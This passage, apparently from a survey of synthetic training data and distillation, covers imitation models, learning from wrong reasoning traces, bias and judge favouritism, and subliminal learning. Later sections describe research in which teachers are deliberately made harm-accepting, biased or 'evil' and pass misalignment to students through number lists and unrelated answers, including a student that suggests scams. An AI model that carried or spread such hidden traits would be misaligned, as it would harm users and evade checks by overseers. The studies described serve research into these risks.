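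Teachers much newer than GPT-3 still make many mistakes when the questions are hard. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, wrote 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems, and 54% of the solutions reached the wrong final answer.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, students such as Alpaca and Vicuna seemed to have almost caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. Their base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

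About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests with fixed right answers, including MMLU and HumanEval, training on this dataset did not improve the students' scores and sometimes lowered them. The clearest case is Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. For this test, the researchers also trained students on a second dataset of 6,000 similar questions that ChatGPT had written and answered.

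| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Only answers that exactly match the reference count as correct, so a student trained to reply in friendly paragraphs can lose points even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind between conversational data and the tests. The same effect would exaggerate the benefit of the 6,000 short answers, which taught the right format but probably few of the facts tested, since the test used different questions.

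The students did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it gave a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone before training and 98% afterwards. In one example, both models explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT's mostly correct answer has an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The student uses the same layout, but its explanation is completely wrong, which a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice.

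In that example, ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, so the student did not inherit a mistake. The student had learned what an expert answer looks like without the knowledge needed to write a correct one. A student can therefore give wrong answers even if every answer in its training data is right, and filtering out the teacher's wrong answers would not prevent this.

### What reasoning traces changed

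Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could not close the gap with ChatGPT in factual knowledge, programming and problem solving without an enormous dataset or a better base model. This now looks too pessimistic for problem solving. Reasoning models write out a long trace of attempts, checks and corrections before the final answer, and students can learn a great deal from these traces.

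Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 problems to 17. Less than two years after the imitation study, a small dataset had produced a large gain on a test where style does not affect the score. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a student with only 7 billion parameters on 1.2 million examples, and it reached 53% on AIME 2025.

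Gudibande and colleagues had recommended improving base models, which had become much better since LLaMA, but the kind of solutions used for training also mattered. Li and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and separately on conventional short solutions. The long traces raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 84.8 to 89.2, while the short solutions lowered it to 70.4.

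The gains in knowledge were much smaller. The student trained on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.0 on MMLU, down from 74.1 before training. Traces from QwQ raised the score by about four points, but careful reasoning also helps on many MMLU questions, so the student may not have learned new facts.

### Scattered and systematic errors

A student with the lowest possible training loss gives each answer the same probability as its teacher does, so if it samples from those probabilities, it is wrong exactly as often as the teacher. At temperature 0, it always writes its most likely answer (treating an answer as a single token), so its error rate depends on how the teacher's mistakes are distributed.

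In the muffin problem from *WizardMath*, the correct saving is \$42, and forgetting the 20% discount gives \$66. Suppose a careless teacher writes \$42 in 60% of its answers and each of eight wrong amounts in 5%. Suppose also that a forgetful teacher omits the discount and writes \$66 in 60% of its answers, and writes \$42 in the other 40%.

With enough data, the careless teacher's student gives \$42 a probability of 0.6 and each wrong amount 0.05. At temperature 0 it always answers \$42, so it is more accurate than its training answers. At the same temperature, the forgetful teacher's student always answers \$66, which is wrong, even though 40% of its training answers were right.

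Intermediate temperatures have a weaker version of the same effect. At temperature $T$, a model picks answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$, this squares each probability before rescaling. The careless teacher's student is then right 95% of the time, and the forgetful teacher's student is right 31% of the time.

More data helps in one case and hurts in the other. The next table gives the chance that \$42 is the most frequent answer in the dataset, with ties broken at random.

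| Answers in the dataset | Careless teacher | Forgetful teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 2% |

Few datasets contain 101 answers to the same question, but a student also generalises from similar questions. A teacher that usually leaves out discounts will do so in problems about both shoes and train tickets. Real teachers make random errors on some kinds of question and consistent errors on others, so an overall error rate is a poor guide to what a student will inherit.

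### Using the teacher to correct the student

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a related result for regression, where a model predicts a number. Their teacher smooths its predictions too strongly, which introduces a fixed bias, and the student learns to match those predictions on new inputs. They construct a class of problems in which the student's worst-case squared error stays above a positive constant, no matter how much labelled data the teacher has or how strongly the student smooths its own predictions.

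Their remedy keeps the biased teacher but has it predict the student's errors instead of the answers:

1. The student makes predictions for examples with known correct answers.
2. Subtracting the correct answers gives the student's errors, or residuals.
3. The teacher learns to predict these errors, and estimates them for new inputs that have no known answers.
4. The student corrects its predictions by the estimated errors, and the process repeats.

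A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the teacher recovers only 80% of any quantity it has to learn. A student that matches the teacher predicts 8 and never improves. Under the new method, a student that starts at 0 is short by 10. The teacher estimates the shortfall as 8, so the student moves to 8. It is now short by 2, the teacher estimates 1.6, and the student moves to 9.6. After $k$ rounds, the remaining error is $10 \times 0.2^k$, so the teacher's bias slows the student but no longer limits how close it can get to the right answer.

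In the class of problems that Yamamoto and Wainwright construct, this method's squared error falls as fast as any method's can, up to a constant factor. In a typical case it is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, so eight times as much data cuts the squared error to a quarter.

The experiments used regression problems, small neural networks and a ten-class image dataset, but no language models. On images, the method did better than plain matching when the new images were heavily degraded compared with the teacher's training images, but slightly worse when the degradation was slight.

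The obstacle for instruction evolution is step 2, which needs correct answers that rewritten questions usually lack. Seeds with reference solutions, such as the problems in GSM8K, could supply some if the student makes the same kinds of errors on the seeds as on the rewrites. The teacher must also recover at least part of each error. If it recovers none of an error, for instance because it lacks the relevant fact, repeating the process changes nothing.

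### Training on wrong answers on purpose

Li and colleagues tested whether training only on wrong answers severely harms a student's performance, as it should if students simply copied mistakes. They used 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and compared correct traces with an equal number that led to a wrong answer, and with correct traces that they had damaged in various ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

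| Traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers still improved the student. It scored 3.2 points below the student trained on correct traces, which is a third of the total gain of 9.6 points, though Li and colleagues emphasise how small the gap is. The gap is also uncertain, because most of it comes from three AIME problems.

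The surprising result with random digits may occur because the errors are spread across the wrong digits. If 70% of the digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the original digit survives in 30% of cases and comes back by chance in another 7%. Its total probability is therefore 37%, compared with 7% for each of the nine wrong digits. When all digits are random, every digit, including the original, has a probability of 10%, and the student's performance collapses. Li and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and a student that could already do arithmetic would also be less affected by the noise for a while.

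Shuffling two thirds of the steps harmed the student more than randomising 70% of the digits, even though shuffling left each step intact. After training on shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering out bad answers helps the student. For each filter, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied the filter, and trained a student on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics questions, the student trained on a random selection of answers averaged 41.6 over eight tests, and the student trained only on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0. Some filters did better than random selection for code and science, but filtering did not clearly beat training on all the answers in any subject. They therefore left the answers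 in their final dataset unfiltered.

This doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong teacher, so there may have been few mistakes to remove. A verifier also makes mistakes, and filtering shifts the data towards easier questions.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues is larger and better controlled. They divided Qwen3-4B's 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with the right final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, and trained students from several model families on each set. On five mathematics tests, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. The pattern held under ordinary and dynamic fine-tuning. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups differed by about one point on average.

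The sets were not perfectly matched, since a model's wrong solutions come disproportionately from harder problems. If harder problems teach more, this could have hidden some of the damage. But another experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the choice of problems mattered little. Students trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times in eight improved about as much as students trained on a random selection.

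Most surprisingly, training on wrong solutions made the student better at solving the same problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training problems before training and 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on wrong solutions to them, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. If the student had reached the lowest possible loss, it would have repeated the wrong answers. Evidently its training stopped well short of that, and it learned how to work through a problem before it memorised each solution's final answer.

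Wrong solutions can help when correct ones are scarce. A smaller student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% on the mathematics tests. Adding five wrong traces for every correct one raised the average to 26.4%, though the benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

Other studies mostly point the same way:

- *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that students with unfiltered traces beat students that had seen only traces with correct final answers. It also cites Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that traces with wrong answers helped but correct ones helped more.
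- In *Shape of Thought* (2025), traces by a stronger model that ended in a wrong answer could teach a student more than correct solutions by people. This comparison also changes the style, and the paper itself suggests that model-written traces are closer to what the student would write.
- Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a programming agent on changes to existing software without running any tests on them. The teacher made a change, wrote a description of it, and then tried to reproduce it from the description. How closely the two versions had to agree made almost no difference to the student at the scales they tested.

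*SERA* relied on agreement between a teacher's two attempts, which doesn't guarantee correctness, so it never directly compared tested code with untested code. Still, after training on 8,000 examples from one large project, the student matched its teacher on that project.

### Why the damage was small

Most steps in a solution with a wrong final answer are usually correct. If a teacher leaves out the discount in the muffin problem, it still correctly works out the number of cartons, multiplies by the listed prices, and subtracts. The student then trains on one misreading of the question and several correct steps.

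The loss reflects this because it sums one term per token. Yu and colleagues' solutions averaged 1,337 tokens, so a ten-token mistake would contribute less than 1% of the terms in an average solution. Later steps that follow correctly from a wrong number are still good practice for the student.

The students also knew a lot of mathematics already. Yu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Hypothesis, that distillation of long traces mainly teaches a way of working, such as dividing a problem into parts and keeping a derivation going, which lets the student use knowledge it already has. Two results support this hypothesis. Students improved when trained on problems they could already solve, and they did worse when the steps in the traces were shuffled.

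Finally, the researchers chose these solutions because the final answer was wrong, whatever the cause. The causes may include arithmetic slips, missed cases and misread questions, so across thousands of problems the mistakes are probably mostly unrelated. None of the experiments used a teacher that, like the forgetful teacher above, made the same mistake every time. A student would be much more likely to adopt a mistake that consistent.

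### Whether this extends to facts

Wrong facts are likely to do more harm. In "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", the wrong name is the answer and makes up much of the sentence, so little correct text surrounds it. Nothing else in the sentence conflicts with the error either. A student that has learned arithmetic gives "12 × 3 = 35" a low probability wherever it occurs, but it can detect a wrong capital only if it has learned the right one. Pretraining may have supplied enough evidence about a well-known city to outweigh a few bad examples, but it may have supplied none about the population of a small village.

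Factual errors are also more likely to be systematic. A slip in a long calculation can happen at any step, but a model that has learned an outdated capital will tend to name it each time. The backwards advice about boiling an egg at altitude is also a factual error. It looks like reasoning but rests on a false rule, and a teacher that has learned the rule will apply it to rice and potatoes too.

The experiments above don't show whether a student learns particular false statements from its training data. Yu and colleagues tested their students on general knowledge and science, and found the same small differences after training on science questions. But those tests measure how well a student answers new questions, so they would not detect a particular false statement it had learned. To find out, one would have to repeat the same false claim throughout a dataset and then ask the student about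 it.

Gudibande and colleagues share a view, which they attribute to John Schulman and others, that fine-tuning a model on facts it has not already learned trains it to guess, even when those facts are correct. Suppose the teacher correctly states that a village was founded in 1287, but the student has never encountered the village. The loss rewards the student for giving a precise year without any basis. When asked about another unfamiliar village, the student may then make up a year. Answers such as "I don't know" would teach the opposite habit, but *WizardLM*'s rule against short answers containing "sorry" removes many of them.

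## Stereotypes, safety attitudes and partial judges: biases carried by generated data

A student trained only on its teacher's correct physics solutions can still pick up the teacher's attitudes, such as a willingness to risk someone's safety to finish a job. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested this by changing a teacher's attitude to harm and then measuring the same attitude in its students.

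### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

Tang and Yen used ManagerBench, a test in which a model makes operational decisions. In one scenario, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model turns down the harmful option. Pragmatism is measured on scenarios where only property is at risk, as the share in which the model accepts the loss and gets the job done.

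The researchers made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They trained both versions on the same 22 short scenarios, but with opposite endings. One scenario, about a change with a two percent chance of injury, ends either with holding the change back or with treating the risk as low enough to proceed. The training hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following.

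Each teacher then answered science and mathematics questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher answered correctly at least once, which left 6,943 for the Qwen teachers. The students therefore trained on correct answers to the same questions, and only the version of the teacher that wrote them differed. The table gives harm avoidance in percent for the six pairs of teacher family and student, with the teachers' own scores in italics.

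| Model | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B* | | *50.6* | *24.9* | *56.3* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B* | | *36.8* | *21.2* | *48.0* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
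| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, the results for all three students fall in the expected order. Students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the original teacher, which Tang and Yen summarise as the harm-accepting teacher reducing harm avoidance. But Ministral-8B and Granite still avoided harm more often than they had before any training. The figures fit better with students moving roughly towards their teacher's level. Ministral-8B started at 14%, below even the harm-accepting teacher, so training with that teacher raised its rate.

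The Mistral-Small teachers had a weaker and less consistent effect, and Granite's score was nearly the same whichever of them wrote the answers. Ministral-8B changed little, although it comes from the same company as these teachers. The researchers did not find out why.

Training also improved the intended skill, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on unseen science questions from 37% to between 55% and 58% with the Qwen3 teachers. The teacher's attitude made no clear difference to accuracy, so a trainer who checked only that skill would have had no reason to prefer one student to another. Pragmatism fell as harm avoidance rose. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the property loss in 95% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 85% after learning from the harm-avoiding one, so part of what it learned was probably general caution. Two tests of compliance with openly harmful requests showed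 no consistent effect of the teacher's attitude.

### How firm the result is

Tang and Yen repeated the training twice for two of the students with the Qwen3 teachers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap in harm avoidance between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers was 27.7 points in the original run, then 18.7 and 23.2 in the repeats. For Granite, it was 23.5 points, then 18.6 and 16.7. The table above shows the original runs, which had the largest gap for both models, but even the smallest gap, 16.7 points, is substantial.

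They also trained a control teacher on 22 neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres. Its harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the original teacher's, although in a pilot with a different training format, a neutral control had reproduced about two thirds of the shift when models answered without reasoning first. No student was trained on the control teacher's answers, so some of the difference between the original teacher's students and the others could come from the teachers' extra training rather than its content. The comparison between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers is more reliable because both were trained on the same scenarios.

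To find out what carried the attitude, the researchers looked for tokens in the answers where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would have chosen differently. These made up about 2% of the text, and most were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. Leaving them out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random tokens made little difference. These few tokens therefore accounted for much of the effect, but not all of it. Earlier experiments had passed traits on through meaningless data such as lists of numbers, but mostly between models with the same base.

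Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the gap for any combination of rewriter and student, and it could add its own bias. When Ministral-8B, the least harm-avoiding of the three students, paraphrased the answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell below its starting level even when the answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher.

Further training on pairs of safer and less safe answers helped more, raising harm avoidance for all the students tested. But the harm-accepting teacher's students still scored lower than the original teacher's, at 39% versus 52% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% versus 73% for Granite. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from the same safety dataset lowered harm avoidance to between 3% and 8%, and the students complied with far more harmful requests.

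### Learning from probabilities alone

In a separate experiment, the students trained on no text from a teacher at all. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the 6,943 questions, and a Qwen3 teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each piece of text. If $S(y \mid q)$ is the probability the student gives to its answer $y$ to question $q$, and $T(y \mid q)$ is the teacher's, training minimises the average of

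$$\log S(y \mid q) - \log T(y \mid q)$$

over answers the student writes. Suppose the student gave a word a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the word contributes $\log(0.2/0.4) \approx -0.69$, and training tends to make it more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the word contributes about 1.39, and training tends to make it less likely.

The table gives each student's harm avoidance, averaged over three runs, by the teacher that supplied the probabilities:

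| Student | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 39.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% |

When the students reasoned before answering, the difference between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers was significant in every run. It was smaller than with the teachers' text, but the training settings also differed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-avoiding teacher did no better than the original, so the whole effect came from the harm-accepting one. Granite's attitude shifted without any gain in skill. Its accuracy on unseen science questions fell in all nine runs, partly because some answers ran too long.

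Qian and colleagues found that students often learn best from solutions in their own style. A student that writes its own answers keeps that style, but evidently still picks up the teacher's attitude if the teacher scores them.

### Does synthetic data always amplify bias?

Training on generated text does not always make a student model more socially biased than it was before, nor does it always make the student more biased than its teacher. Textbooks and papers often warn that such training makes social bias worse, which can mean either. Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, list bias amplification among the risks of synthetic data.

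Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, measured stereotypes with questions that can't be answered from the text provided. For example, if a text says only that a man and a woman applied for a job, the right answer to "Which of them is bad with computers?" is "unknown". The bias score is in effect the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype. If a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite ones and 60 "unknown" answers to 100 questions, it scores 20.

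The researchers compared an ordinary teacher with a misaligned one, whose safety training they had weakened. Both wrote stories and code, and filters removed any text that mentioned the stereotyped group. The table shows the change in a Llama-3.1-8B student's score, averaged over four stereotypes.

| Teacher and type of data | After 3 passes through the data | After 6 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, code | −7.9 | −6.9 |
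| Ordinary, stories | −3.4 | −6.4 |
| Misaligned, code | +13.2 | +4.5 |
| Misaligned, stories | +21.6 | +22.0 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that ordinary synthetic data tends to reduce bias. This slightly overstates the result, because the ordinary teacher in this comparison apparently also had a prompt that presented the stereotype as fact. When the ordinary teacher wrote stories without such a prompt, the student's score rose by 0.9, practically no change, compared with 4.7 for the misaligned teacher without the prompt. So the experiment shows that generated data need not increase bias, but it is weaker evidence that such data normally reduces it.

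The model family also mattered. Mistral-7B's score rose by 19.3 with stories from a misaligned version of itself, but only by 6.6 with stories from the misaligned Llama. The score of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another family, rose by 13.5 with stories from its own misaligned version and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. Llama's data thus increased bias in two students and slightly reduced it in a third. But in Tang and Yen's experiments, Granite took on the Qwen3 teachers' attitude almost as strongly as Qwen2.5-7B did, so choosing a teacher from a different family doesn't reliably protect the student.

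The strongest evidence for amplification comes from models that train repeatedly on their own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model of only 0.5 billion parameters this way on short biographies it wrote of people in 28 professions. They measured the gap between men and women in how accurately the model recognised their professions. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap grew from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model had lost most of its general knowledge, so the smaller gap is hardly an improvement. Another measure of social bias rose under both methods. In the first round, the gap widened while general knowledge barely declined, which supports the researchers' warning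 that bias can grow before other damage is obvious.

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) reports a different pattern. Over three generations of instruction data from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, gender bias settled at a level typical of the model, regardless of where it started. For example, if that level were 20 and each generation closed half the distance to it, bias that started at 10 would rise to 15 and then 17.5, while bias that started at 30 would fall to 25 and then 22.5. The same process can therefore look like amplification or reduction, depending on the starting level. Three generations of one small model are too few to establish a general rule, but most of the results with the Qwen3 teachers look similar.

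A student can also show a bias more often than its teacher. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, deliberately gave teachers biases such as favouring a certain brand. In one setting, the teacher showed the bias in 69.4% of its responses and the student in 76.9%. Sampling the student at a low temperature could produce this increase, as it does with systematic errors. But a low temperature would make rare behaviour rarer, so it would not explain the results in another setting, where students showed the bias about 6 to 29 times as often as their teachers on tasks outside the training data. Those students had apparently generalised the bias more widely than their teachers had.

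Synthetic data does not always amplify bias, but a teacher's bias is still a good reason for concern. A trainer can measure the same bias in the teacher and in the student before and after training. Without the measurement before training, the trainer cannot tell whether the data made the student more biased.

### Judges related to the teacher

Evaluating a student can introduce another bias when the judge is related to the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

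Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score compares the related judge's verdict with the average of both judges, then averages the result over the two students:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right), \qquad A(i,j) = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Both averages are 50%, and the score is 20%. Changing the judge would change which student wins.

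| Pair of teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues describe the problem as widespread, but all the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't reveal a preference they share.

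The researchers then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using Mistral-7B students and teachers from the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output, student given the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output, student given different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
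| Same family but different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's preferences reached the final student through an intermediate model with almost no loss. This is a practical problem because developers often don't disclose which models' output went into their training data. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) similarly concludes that agreement within a group of models may be inherited rather than independent, so adding more judges may help less than it seems.

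The leakage grew with the share of generated data in the mix, with no safe threshold. It was much smaller (5.2%) when the student learned the teacher's preferences from pairs of better and worse answers instead of being fine-tuned on the teacher's text. It was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics.

Style seems to account for much of the judges' bias toward their own students. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

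### How much of the preference is deserved

A judge might prefer its own family's answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using 9,312 judgements by models from four families. Answer quality distorts a direct measure of how much a judge favours its own family over the others. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers instead compared different judges on the same answers. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points. Qwen's judge had the same bias towards Qwen's answers.

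The effect averaged 6.7 points across the four families and remained after controlling for human verdicts. More than half of it disappeared after controlling for the probability the judge assigned to each text, so familiarity probably explains much of the effect. The models already existed and were not students trained for the purpose, so the result is a useful check on *Preference Leakage* but not a replication.

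A bias of this size is larger than many differences between models. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 ranking that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.1 points.

In instruction evolution, this favouritism matters less for WizardLM and its closest rivals, which all learned from ChatGPT, than for students with different teachers. Infinity Instruct's answers, for example, came from an unnamed model, and its largest gains were on tests with GPT judges. If that model was also from the GPT family, part of those gains may reflect the judges' preferences. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of answer writers, GPT-4 did badly even though the judge was also a GPT-4 model, so favouritism can't explain its poor result.

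In Li and colleagues' tests, telling a judge to be fair did not help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced a measure of one-sided errors from 17.8 to 7.3. A simpler precaution is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another model family and include some tests that need no judge.

The same preference can affect the data when a judge filters it. DEITA's scorers learned ChatGPT's preferences, and they select from a pool in which ChatGPT wrote many of the answers. If they favour the answers most typical of ChatGPT, the selected data will show ChatGPT's habits more strongly than the pool did.

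## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

In Tang and Yen's experiments, students picked up a teacher's attitude to harm from correct answers to science questions. The answers were in prose, so cautious or careless phrasing might have conveyed the attitude. Cloud, Le and colleagues ruled this out by training students only on numbers, and the students still picked up the teacher's preferences. They called the effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*.

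### Owls and numbers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a model sees before every request, tells a model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The model with this prompt is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers. Given "145, 267, 389", it might write "412, 533, 654".
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, it removed 23% to 38% of the data, and they trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
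4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on these numbers without the prompt about owls. Asked for its favourite animal, it now names the owl much more often.

A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt didn't show the change, so training on numbers alone doesn't cause it. In another control, the researchers shuffled the numbers across all the replies, which kept every number but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, so the preference in that model didn't come only from which numbers the teacher produced most often. When teacher and student were different models, the transfer mostly failed.

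Cloud and colleagues also passed on preferences through computer code, and misalignment, here meaning a general tendency towards harmful answers, through worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, showed that numbers alone can pass on misalignment too. They gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained a student on 40,000 of its number lists. Judge models rated 33.7% of the student's answers to 300 prompts as unsafe, compared with 2.0% for a control student. When asked how to make a quick buck, the "evil" teacher's student suggested scams, while the control student suggested selling unused items online.

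### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that the teacher has taken one small training step to lower some loss, such as one that is low when the model prefers owls. If the student then takes one small enough step towards the teacher's output on any data, that step does not move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss.

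The first-order argument is short. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the central part of it. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $g$ the gradient of the teacher's loss at that point. The teacher moves against the gradient by

$$\Delta_T = -a\,g$$

with a small step size $a > 0$. Let $z(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on the number data, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. The teacher's step changes these outputs by about $J\Delta_T$. The student tries to reproduce the new outputs by minimising half the squared difference between them and its own. At $\theta_0$, the gradient of this imitation loss is $-J^\top J \Delta_T$, so the student moves by

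$$\Delta_S = b\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

with a step size $b > 0$. The resulting change in the teacher's loss is approximately

$$g \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{1}{a}\,\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{b}{a}\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the teacher's loss cannot rise. The argument doesn't depend on what the data is about. Language models train on log-probabilities instead of squared differences, which puts another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$ but doesn't change the sign.

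In a model with only two parameters, learning to love owls might raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. If the output on number lists is three times the first parameter, the teacher's output rises by 0.3. The student can match it only by raising its own first parameter, which also makes it like owls more. But if the output is twice the first parameter minus the second, the two changes cancel ($0.2 - 0.2 = 0$). Teacher and student then produce the same numbers, so the student learns nothing about owls. The theorem allows this because it only rules out movement in the wrong direction.

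### What the theorem does not cover

Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at $\theta_0$. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined training over many steps with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that correspond to no digit. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%.

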